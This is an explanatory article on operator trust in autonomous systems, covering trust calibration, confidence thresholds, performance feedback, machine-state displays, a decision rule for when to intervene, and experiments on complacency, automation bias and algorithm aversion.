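# Operator trust in autonomous systems: confidence thresholds, performance feedback and machine-state displays

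## Trust, reliance and machine state: the basic ideas

Operator trust in autonomous systems is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. An autonomous system carries out a task largely by itself while a person, the operator, supervises and can step in. Operators include pilots using an autopilot, drone controllers, and workers in a plant's control room. They have to keep deciding whether to let the machine act. Researchers study how people make that decision, how it goes wrong, and whether a better display would improve it.

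Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, describe a case that illustrates most of the problem. An unmanned ground vehicle is crossing rough terrain while its operator works from a remote command centre. The vehicle's sensors detect nearby obstacles in detail, but the data link is too narrow to send all of that detail to the operator. The operator can let the vehicle drive itself or switch to a high-bandwidth link and drive it by hand. Losing the vehicle could end the mission, but driving it by hand the whole way leaves its autonomous capability unused and adds to the operator's work.

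Trust is the operator's attitude that the vehicle will do the task well in an uncertain situation. This wording follows Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, whose definition many later studies repeat. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the vehicle in automatic control or following its advice. An operator over-relies by leaving the vehicle in automatic control as it heads into a crater, when taking over would have saved it, and under-relies by taking over on ground the vehicle would have crossed safely. Older work calls these errors misuse and disuse.

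The vehicle's reliability is the share of cases it gets right over a period, such as 90 stretches of ground out of 100. Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust and what the machine can do. An operator who expects this vehicle to cross 99 stretches out of 100 trusts it too much, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little.

### What a display can show

The operator cannot see the terrain, so most of what they know about the vehicle comes from a screen. Machine state includes what the machine is doing now, what mode it is in, what information it is using, and how close it is to its limits. A mode is one of the distinct ways a machine can be set to behave, here automatic or manual control. A display of mode and current action shows who is driving and where the vehicle is heading, but not whether it will get there.

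Machine confidence is the machine's own estimate of the probability that it is right or will succeed. In the study by Conlon and colleagues, the vehicle derived this estimate from a hundred simulated drives over the same ground. Confidence can also be expressed on other scales. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, describe a proposed scale from −1 (no confidence in achieving the mission's objectives) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 for total uncertainty. Where the figure is a probability, an observer can check its confidence calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. A well-calibrated vehicle should cross 80% of the stretches for which it states 80% confidence.

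A display can also show performance feedback, which is information on how well the machine has done so far, updated during use. For example, it might show that the machine has attempted forty stretches and crossed thirty-six.

A vehicle's record can differ from its confidence figure for the next stretch. A vehicle that has crossed 90 of its last 100 stretches may have a 40% chance of crossing the crater field ahead. Good confidence calibration does not guarantee a useful figure. A vehicle that shows 90% before every stretch and crosses 90% of them has perfect confidence calibration, but the figure does not help its operator decide which stretches to drive by hand. The operator needs what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is trust that changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment. They use functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the machine's separate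 functions and modes. A long-run record does little to support either kind of trust unless someone breaks it down by situation.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a prototype head-mounted display for simulated dogfights that combines several of these items. The colour of a ring shows whether the autonomy or the pilot is flying. A small scale shows whether the aircraft's position is offensive, neutral or defensive, and a figure gives the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds (75% in the example). A separate assessor calculates that figure from past performance in similar situations, so it has features of both machine confidence and a performance record. Transparency is the extent to which a display shows the machine's actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

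### How a threshold turns a number into a report

An operator who is given a number must still judge whether it is good enough. A threshold is a stated level of confidence or performance at which the machine's report, or the operator's proper action, changes. If the mission requires an 80% chance of a safe crossing and the vehicle's estimate is 72%, the screen can show "below the required level". If the requirement is lowered to 60%, the same estimate is reported as "above the required level", although the vehicle has not changed. An operator who does not know the requirement cannot tell from the report how likely a safe crossing is.

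Conlon and colleagues had to set thresholds in two places. The first was for an acceptable drive. Their simulated vehicle lost a point for every move, gained 100 points at the goal and lost 100 in a crater, and they accepted any total of zero or more, which meant reaching the goal within 100 moves. They note that in real operations the user would choose this level. They then had to divide the resulting confidence score, which ran from −1 to 1, into five labels from "very bad" to "very good". "Bad" ran from −0.75 to just under −0.25, where "fair" began. A label is quicker to read than a number, but it loses detail. Scores of −0.74 and −0.26 both appeared as "bad", although −0.26 is much closer to −0.24, which appeared as "fair".

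### Trust, reliance and understanding

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales and reliance by recording what people do. To measure reliance, for instance, Conlon and colleagues took the number of moves the robot made, subtracted the number the participant made by hand, and divided by the total number of moves. If the robot makes 40 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.6. Understanding, which is distinct from both trust and reliance, means knowing what the machine is doing and why, and what it will do next. Testing it requires questions with right and wrong answers, or predictions that the experimenter can check.

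A display can change one of these without changing the others. In the vehicle study, 155 people recruited online steered a simulated robot across a grid. They had fewer failures when the screen showed the robot's computed confidence report than when it showed no report, and they drove more by hand when the report was poor. Their trust ratings rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. Conlon and colleagues suspect this was because the questionnaire asked about performance, which may have led people to rate the robot's driving and ignore its self-assessment. A simpler possible explanation is that people can respond to a warning about one stretch by driving it by hand, without changing their opinion of the robot. Participants also tended to follow reports that the software had picked at random, so following a report did not prove that they understood the machine.

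Lee and See explain why operators' actions don't always match their attitudes. Attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the choice.

Trust does not always predict reliance among professionals either. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested seventeen active-duty military aviators in a multitasking simulation with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. Higher workload did make them more likely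 to switch it on when prompted. With only seventeen participants, the study could have missed an effect of trust. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and also found that the correlation between the two across people was, on average, quite low. Because that result compares different people, it does not rule out that a given operator relies less on automation once their own trust has fallen.

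*When To Seek Help* (2024) found that trust and reliance rose together, with reliance increasing by about 0.63 points for each point of trust. However, participants rated both on a survey, and someone who has just reported trusting a machine will probably also report being willing to rely on it. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than observing how people use the controls.

Understanding can even rise while trust falls. An operator who learns that the vehicle steers badly on loose gravel knows more about it and has good reason to trust it less. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes US defence research on a simulated robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad. Participants understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, its reasoning and the likely outcome. Information about its uncertainty did not raise trust any further, but this is hardly a fault,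 since that information concerns how the robot might be wrong.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Whether more trust helps depends on the machine. Konaev and colleagues recount how, in 2003, a US Patriot missile system in Iraq misclassified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and, in automatic mode, shot it down, killing the pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Lee and See cite the opposite problem in paper mills, where more trust might have helped because some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

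Taylor concludes that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes reduce people's trust in the system. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) applies a similar standard to an experiment in which 255 online supervisors authorised or cancelled a robot's deliveries. Reports of the robot's confidence raised trust only slightly. The paper considers this small rise a good result, because the delivery task was difficult and a larger rise might have been superficial.

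Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities, which is shown by the absence of misuse and disuse. This is a little too simple if trust does not fully determine behaviour, since an operator with well-calibrated trust but no time to act will still make errors.

To judge reliance, a researcher needs to know whether the machine would have succeeded. The table assumes that the operator would succeed by hand.

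| | The machine would succeed | The machine would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator relies on it** | Correct reliance | Error: over-reliance |
| **The operator intervenes** | Error: under-reliance | Correct intervention |

If driving by hand is also risky, the rule for when to rely on the machine has to compare its chance of success with the operator's. Under a definition Taylor borrows, operators over-trust a machine when they believe it is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse. Someone who believes the vehicle succeeds 95% of the time when the true figure is 70% has badly misjudged it, but is still right to let it drive if they would succeed only 50% of the time by hand.

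People can also accept right advice or reject wrong advice by accident. For example, someone who had already reached the right answer alone and then agrees with right advice has not shown that they can tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on advice from AI systems. Ten scored only the final decision, counting acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of right advice as under-reliance. Another ten used measures that also account for what the person had decided before seeing the advice. Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI system, regardless of whether its advice was correct.

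### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory covers both kinds of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which the person in charge searches for cues that something is wrong. For the ground vehicle, the "signal" is a stretch that it would fail to cross. Intervening there is a hit, and leaving the vehicle alone is a miss. On a safe stretch, intervening is a false alarm, and leaving the vehicle alone is a correct rejection. Misses are therefore over-reliance, and false alarms are under-reliance.

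Suppose the vehicle faces 1,000 stretches and would cross 900 of them. The invented counts below compare a cautious operator, who takes over at slight signs of trouble, with a relaxed one, who waits for strong signs.

| | Cautious operator | Relaxed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84 | 50 |
| Misses | 16 | 50 |
| False alarms | 144 | 21 |
| Correct rejections | 756 | 879 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
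| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well someone tells signal from noise, independent of any leaning towards yes or no. The theory pictures the evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for dangerous stretches and one for safe ones, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* gives the formula:

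d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The cautious operator scores 0.99 − (−0.99) and the relaxed operator scores 0 − (−1.99), which both round to 2.0. The two operators tell danger from safety equally well but differ in their criterion, the strength of evidence at which they act.

The hit rate alone would have made the relaxed operator look less perceptive. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about people who watch for rare events. When detections fall during a long watch, the watcher may have lost sensitivity or become more reluctant to respond. Lost sensitivity raises the false-alarm rate and reluctance lowers it, so researchers need that rate to tell which has happened. The overall share of correct decisions is no more reliable than the hit rate. The relaxed operator is right 929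 times and the cautious one 840, but a person who never touched the controls would be right 900 times and miss every danger.

Which operator does better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The cautious operator catches 34 more failures but also makes 123 more needless interventions. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) concerns a setting where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because a miss leaves a person undetected, while a false alarm may lead only to unnecessary braking and a delay.

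The same arithmetic applies to a warning device. An alarm set at the cautious operator's criterion would sound 228 times and be right 37% of the time. Set at the relaxed operator's criterion, it would sound 71 times and be right 70% of the time. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each indicating a different probability that the danger is real. If a designer used both criteria as thresholds in one device, the chance of danger would be 70% at the upper level, 22% at the lower level and 2% when the alarm was silent.

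### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can use theory to work out what a display should achieve if people use it well, and they can check computationally, without an operator, whether a machine's confidence figures match its success rate. Laboratory experiments can show whether a display changes what people do, because the experimenter controls the display and knows when the machine is wrong. But the participants are seldom real operators. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Simulator studies test whether an effect also occurs among trained people doing something close to their job. Accident investigators reconstruct what a display showed and what the crew did in one real failure, but they cannot determine from one accident how often the same display worked well for other crews. Field data and surveys can show how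 operators use a system in service and what they think of it, but usually lack the comparison group needed to isolate the display's effect.

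## What theory predicts a display should do

An operator who lets a machine act risks its failure, but intervening takes effort and the operator may also fail. A display is useful if it leads the operator to choose the option with the smaller expected loss more often than they would using their judgement alone.

### The rule for relying

Let p be the probability that the machine will succeed in the case at hand, and q the probability that the operator would succeed by hand. Let c be the cost of intervening, such as effort and other work left undone, and L the loss from a failure, whoever causes it. Letting the machine act has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and intervening has an expected loss of c + (1 − q)L. The operator should therefore let the machine act when

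(1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − q)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p ≥ q − c/L

The right-hand side is a threshold for the machine's success probability. If q = 0.90 and c = 0.05L, the threshold is 0.85. An operator who would succeed 90% of the time should still leave the task to a machine with an 87% chance, because taking over would add only three percentage points and a gain of more than five is needed to justify it. Higher stakes bring the threshold closer to the operator's own success probability. If the loss from a failure, L, is ten times larger and c stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.895.

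The rule assumes that the operator has time to take over and that relying on the machine now does not affect how well the operator performs later.

### What a confidence figure is worth

Suppose the machine succeeds in 90% of cases and the operator cannot tell easy cases from hard ones. Since 0.90 is above the threshold of 0.85, the operator should always rely on the machine. The expected loss is then 0.10L per case, compared with 0.15L if the operator always intervenes.

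Suppose the machine shows a confidence of 0.99 in half the cases and 0.81 in the other half, and both figures are accurate. The average is still 0.90, but the best action now depends on the case.

| Machine's confidence | Expected loss if the machine acts | Expected loss if the operator intervenes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01L | 0.15L | Let it act |
| 0.81 | 0.19L | 0.15L | Intervene |

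An operator who intervenes only in the second half has an average expected loss of 0.08L. A machine that was right 92% of the time but gave no confidence figure would have the same expected loss, so in this example a usable confidence figure makes up for two percentage points of reliability. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be preferable to a better one that operators cannot understand.

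The gain disappears if the figure carries no information. If the machine showed 0.99 and 0.81 at random, its true success rate would be 90% whichever figure appeared. An operator who knew this would ignore the display and lose 0.10L on average, the same as with no display. One who followed it would intervene needlessly in half the cases and lose 0.125L on average. Even an accurate display would not help with this decision if its two values were 0.94 and 0.86, because both lie above the threshold and the operator would act the same way on either.

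A display that showed only "above 0.85" or "below 0.85" would achieve the same 0.08L as the exact figures. But a built-in threshold suits only one combination of skill, cost and stakes. For a less practised operator with q = 0.80, the correct threshold is 0.75. If that operator intervenes whenever the display shows "below 0.85", their expected loss is 0.25L in cases where relying on the machine would have reduced it to 0.19L. Exact figures let each operator apply their own threshold, provided they know what it is.

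### Trust in place of the calculation

Operators seldom do this arithmetic. Lee and See accept expected-value reasoning as a standard for how much trust a machine deserves, but doubt that it describes how trust develops. They argue that people also judge a machine by its reputation or by the category it seems to belong to, and above all by how they feel about it.

Muir (1987), whom Kraus et al. credit with the idea of calibrated trust, drew on theories of trust between people. According to Lee and See, Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in stages, based first on the predictability of its behaviour, then on its dependability and finally on faith. Muir and Moray (1996) later found the opposite order among operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose and so began with faith. Lee and See conclude that trust develops in no fixed order and grows from whatever information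 is available.

They sort that information under three headings from Lee and Moray (1992). Performance is what the machine does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use fits their intention. A confidence figure or a track record is performance information. Trust that rests on only one of the three can be fragile, and knowledge of process can protect it. In the studies they review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A display that explains why the machine is performing poorly might therefore preserve reliance that a falling confidence figure alone would end.

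Lee and Moray (1994) added the operator's self-confidence. In their account, operators tend to choose manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low, and automatic control when the reverse is true. In the rule, trust is the operator's estimate of p and self-confidence is their estimate of q, and either can be wrong. An operator whose true success rate is 0.90 but who believes it is 0.98 will apply a threshold of 0.93. They will take over from a machine that correctly shows 0.92, which raises the expected loss from 0.08L to 0.15L. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. A perfect display of the machine's chance of success would not correct that error, so there is a case for showing operators their own record as well.

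Trust also takes time to change. In Lee and Moray's equations, the response to a fault is largest at first and then fades exponentially. The equations accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' patterns of reliance. If trust adjusts to a machine's new capability with a time constant of ten minutes, 37% of the gap between them remains after ten minutes and 5% after thirty. Trust could not keep up with a machine whose chances of success changed from one minute to the next. A confidence display for such a machine would have to prompt action directly, as the robot's reports seem to have done in the experiment by Conlon and colleagues.

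Slow changes in trust matter more when operators can observe a machine only by using it. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller switches it off, and then can't see it perform well enough to regain that trust. Lee and See argue that a small initial difference in trust can therefore lead one operator to use fully automatic control and another to use fully manual control. A display that showed what the disengaged controller would have done, and how confident it was, might give the operator a reason to trust it again.

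Lee and See's three tests of appropriate trust are calibration, specificity and resolution. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an operator's trust in the machine with the 0.99 and 0.81 cases moves only between 0.91 and 0.89. The operator's average trust is right, so it looks well calibrated. But because trust never falls below 0.85, the operator relies on the machine every time and gains nothing from the confidence figure.

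### Attention and skill

A good figure helps only if the operator looks at it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains complacency, the tendency to check automation too little, as a matter of attention. It arises when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The review also links complacency, through attention, to automation bias, which includes following a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Experiments have found complacency in experienced pilots as well as novices.

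Checking less may be sensible. Lee and See cite Moray's (2003) argument that operators may balance the time and effort of looking against the probability of a failure. If a machine fails once in 10,000 cases, even a check that always catches failures is worth at most 1/10,000 of the loss a failure would cause. On this view, telling operators to be more vigilant will achieve little. A display would help more by making checks quicker and easier or by marking the cases worth checking.

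Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that attentional capacity shrinks when workload is low. If they are right, relieving operators of competing tasks will not always leave them more attention for the machine.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) traced the problem to designers, who automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. They install the machine because it does the job better than a person, so the operator has no reliable way to check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge also argued from vigilance research that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens.

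Taking over is also difficult because manual skills decline without practice and operators lose their feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get this feel. In the rule, relying on the machine lowers q and raises c. An operator who began with q = 0.90 may be at 0.80 after years of monitoring, and a threshold of 0.85 then leads to interventions that do more harm than good. The rule also omits the value of practice because it treats each case separately. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, which could be worthwhile even if the machine would do better in every case during that period.

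Bainbridge argued that operators will not watch a display of target values and acceptable ranges if the computer rarely fails. A computer that can calculate the acceptable range can also do the monitoring and sound the alarm, but someone must then notice when the alarm is broken. A good automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", with the automation itself monitoring the variables it controls for unusual movements.

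### Transparency in three levels

Where Bainbridge doubted that operators would watch, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, asked what they would need to see. Their model builds on Endsley's (1995) theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of a changing situation into perceiving its elements, understanding them together and projecting what will happen next. They apply a similar division to information about the machine:

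- **Level 1:** its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require a display's levels to build on one another, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome. Extra information also takes effort to read. In the worked example, the confidence figure saves 0.02L per case, so the display is not worth consulting each time if the effort of reading it outweighs that saving. Chen and colleagues expect that computing the chance of success for the operator would offset some of the extra work.

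Like Taylor, they expect trust to fall when a display reveals that a machine is unreliable. They also list an outcome missing from a simple choice between relying and intervening: the operator overrides a machine that is wrong but makes the wrong correction. Displaying the machine's confidence cannot prevent that error, because it depends on the operator's ability. A later summary by Chen, Barnes and colleagues reports better performance with more transparent machines in simulation experiments. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* extends the model to include transparency in both directions between operator and machine, for machines that act more like teammates than tools.

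### Predictions for three displays

Most of the predictions below are inferences from these theories, which were not written to compare a threshold, a continuous confidence trace and a mode display.

| | Threshold report | Continuous confidence trace | Mode display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliance rule** | Works as well as exact figures if it suits the operator and the stakes; can do harm otherwise | Helps only if the values cross the operator's own threshold | Helps if the machine's chances differ between modes |
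| **Trust models** | Prompts action before trust has adjusted, but shows only coarse differences | Helps trust follow changes in capability | Helps operators trust each function separately |
| **Attention account** | Can draw attention back, especially with a sound; silence may encourage fewer checks | Does little while the operator is busy elsewhere | Fails if the mode changes unnoticed |
| **Bainbridge** | Necessary for rare faults, but somebody must check the alarm | Goes unwatched if failures are rare, but could reveal a fault that the controller is masking | Necessary for knowing who is doing what |
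| **Chen and colleagues** | Suits urgent decisions but omits detail about the outcome | Supports the decision to intervene, at some cost in workload | Shows the current state but not the likely result |

The theories differ most on the continuous trace. According to the rule and the trust models, the trace is better the more accurately it follows the machine's chances. Bainbridge and the attention account imply that this accuracy hardly matters if the operator is looking elsewhere. The two positions are compatible if an alert brings the operator to the screen and the trace then helps them decide what to do. The operator would still depend on the alert, because a missed alert would leave the trace unread.

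Researchers also disagree about how easy a display should be to read. Chen and colleagues favour graphics that operators can take in quickly, to limit workload. Bainbridge speculated that operators might learn less about a process if its display spared them from thinking about it. If so, an easily read display would help with routine decisions but leave operators less prepared for unfamiliar faults. A short experiment would probably detect only the improvement in routine decisions.

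Mode displays are the least disputed. An operator who mistakes the mode may apply the right rule but use the wrong success probability, or wait for the machine to do something it is not set to do. However, Bainbridge warned against screens that show only the data relevant to the current mode, because a screen ideal for normal operation can hide an abnormal condition as it develops.

### Whether trust is the right target

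The reliance rule has no term for trust. Some researchers conclude that the goal of a display should be good reliance, or understanding, and that trust is a distraction. Patton and Wickens found a weak correlation between trust and reliance, which supports this view.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object more broadly that calibrating trust requires a correct answer against which to judge the machine, a fixed standard, and a settled list of goals and options. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks a decision aid which of two paths to take. The aid correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The aid deserved trust about distance, but the hiker also needed to consider shelter and the option of waiting. Benk and Sokol want researchers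 to study how people and machines define the problem together.

This objection also applies to measuring reliance, because a hiker who follows a correct recommendation would still count as a success. It comes closer to supporting measures of understanding. Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that the field only needs better mathematics, such as the account of reliance by Guo and colleagues (2024), which draws on statistical decision theory. They answer that such mathematics works only once someone has defined the problem. The rule p ≥ q − c/L also depends on having defined the problem first.

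Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they trace the idea to operators of industrial systems. Much of the work that operators supervise is well defined in this sense. Whether a vehicle crosses a stretch of ground, for example, can be checked. Their objection to trust calibration applies with more force to unforeseen faults, for which a machine may have no sound basis for any confidence figure. The most a display could usefully show then is that the machine has not been tested in the current conditions.

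Measuring trust alongside reliance also remains useful. Operators may rely little on a machine because they distrust it or because they lack time to engage it, and a better confidence display would address only the distrust. When failures are rare, an attentive operator and an inattentive one can have identical records for months. Asking them what they expect the machine to do could reveal the difference before an accident.

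Reliance is easy to score wrongly. Suppose an operator follows the rule exactly in 200 cases, where the machine's probability of success is 0.99 in half and 0.81 in the other half. On average, the machine will fail in one of the 100 cases left to it, and would have succeeded in 81 of the 100 where the operator intervened. A researcher who judges each decision by whether the machine would have succeeded will therefore count 82 errors. An operator who always relied on the machine would make only 20 errors by that count, but would have a higher expected loss. To score reliance fairly, a researcher has to judge each decision by the probabilities and costs at the time.

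## Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

Few experiments specify the consequences and probabilities needed for a fully fair score of reliance. Most count how often participants follow the machine when it is wrong or reject its output when it is right, or compare participants' results with what the machine would have achieved alone. The classic experiments also used displays that gave a verdict, such as a warning or a recommended action, without indicating the machine's confidence level.

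### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a personal-computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the main experiment, in which 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions.

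Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, as it did when the gauges were normal, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key.

For half the participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels. Everyone knew that the software could miss malfunctions, but the experimenters also told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks.

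The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the next eleven blocks, the group whose software had constant reliability caught fewer of the faults that the software missed. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of these faults, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up. According to the 1992 report, people decide early what a device is like if it always behaves the same way, and then stop re-examining it.

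Whether the software caught 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions made no significant difference to the constant group. People who had to catch seven faults in every block were apparently no more watchful than people who had to catch two. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators match their reliance to a machine's reliability. However, if the groups were equal in size, each reliability level had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

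The constant group gained no measurable benefit from looking at the gauges less. The variable group caught many more faults and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The experimenters set no penalty for missed faults, so neglecting the gauges might have been sensible if it had improved performance on the manual tasks. In a separate experiment where the gauges were the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught the faults very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. Competing tasks thus seem necessary for the effect, as the attention account of complacency predicts.

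### Following a machine that is wrong

The software in that simulation could err only by failing to report a fault, but an aid that recommends actions can also recommend the wrong one. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

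The report describes an experiment with 80 students that appears to be the one Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always accurate. There were 100 events over about an hour. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions on the other six.

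Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.) Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
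|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong or silent | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it failed, so they were better off with it overall. This assumes all errors are equally bad. If an error on the twelve failures were more than about 1.8 times as bad as an error elsewhere, the students would have been better off without the aid.

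On average, the aided students believed their aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. By the usual definition their trust was too low, yet they relied on the aid too much. A display that corrected their estimate upwards would have improved their trust calibration but might have made the over-reliance worse. Their opinions were still related to their behaviour, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44).

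Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. There was no significant effect from having a second crew member, from an instruction that they must verify every recommendation, or from adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation on the screen. Only training that explained omission and commission errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. The "Verify" prompt appeared with every recommendation, right or wrong, so it could not help anyone decide which ones to check.

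Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) observed pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials, as they flew scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing cues that would have justified their actions. In related work, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. Questionnaires about what operators would do and operators' recollections of what the display showed are therefore poor guides to over-reliance.

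### Rejecting a machine that is better

Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found under-reliance when they asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from an automated aid. The aid made about half as many errors as the students did. When the students could choose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them a reward, most chose their own, even after learning that the aid had done better. In 2003, Dzindolet's group again studied how feedback affects such choices.

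People may also accept an aid and still use it badly. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had people do a yes-or-no detection task alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. The more reliable the aid was, the further people fell short of what they could have achieved with it.

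A habit that is harmless with a poor aid can be harmful with a good one. The calculation below illustrates this for an observer who is right 84% of the time alone, which corresponds to a d′ of 2 when half the trials contain a signal. The observer does best by requiring less evidence for the aid's answer and more for the opposite answer, with a larger adjustment for a more reliable aid. The calculation assumes that the aid's errors are independent of the observer's.

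| Aid's reliability | Correct answers if the observer ignores the aid | Correct answers if the observer makes the best use of it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 84.1% | 96.7% |

Ignoring the weakest aid lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and ignoring the strongest lowers it by more than twelve. An observer who copied the strongest aid would be right 96% of the time and so get nearly all the possible gain. Real participants fall between the two columns because they give the aid some weight. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that people's tendency to under-use an aid becomes more appropriate as the aid gets worse.

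Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied whether people still rely on a machine after seeing it make mistakes. Participants made forecasts, such as how well students would do given their admissions data, and could stake a bonus on either their own forecasts or those of a more accurate statistical model. People who had watched the model forecast chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

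Later studies have not consistently found that people are averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found "algorithm appreciation": people moved their estimates further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This was not a direct replication of the earlier work, because participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may welcome an algorithm's advice at first and then judge its mistakes harshly. In their experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among people with forecasting expertise. Operators supervising a machine usually meet both conditions, so the findings on aversion may apply to them better than the findings on appreciation.

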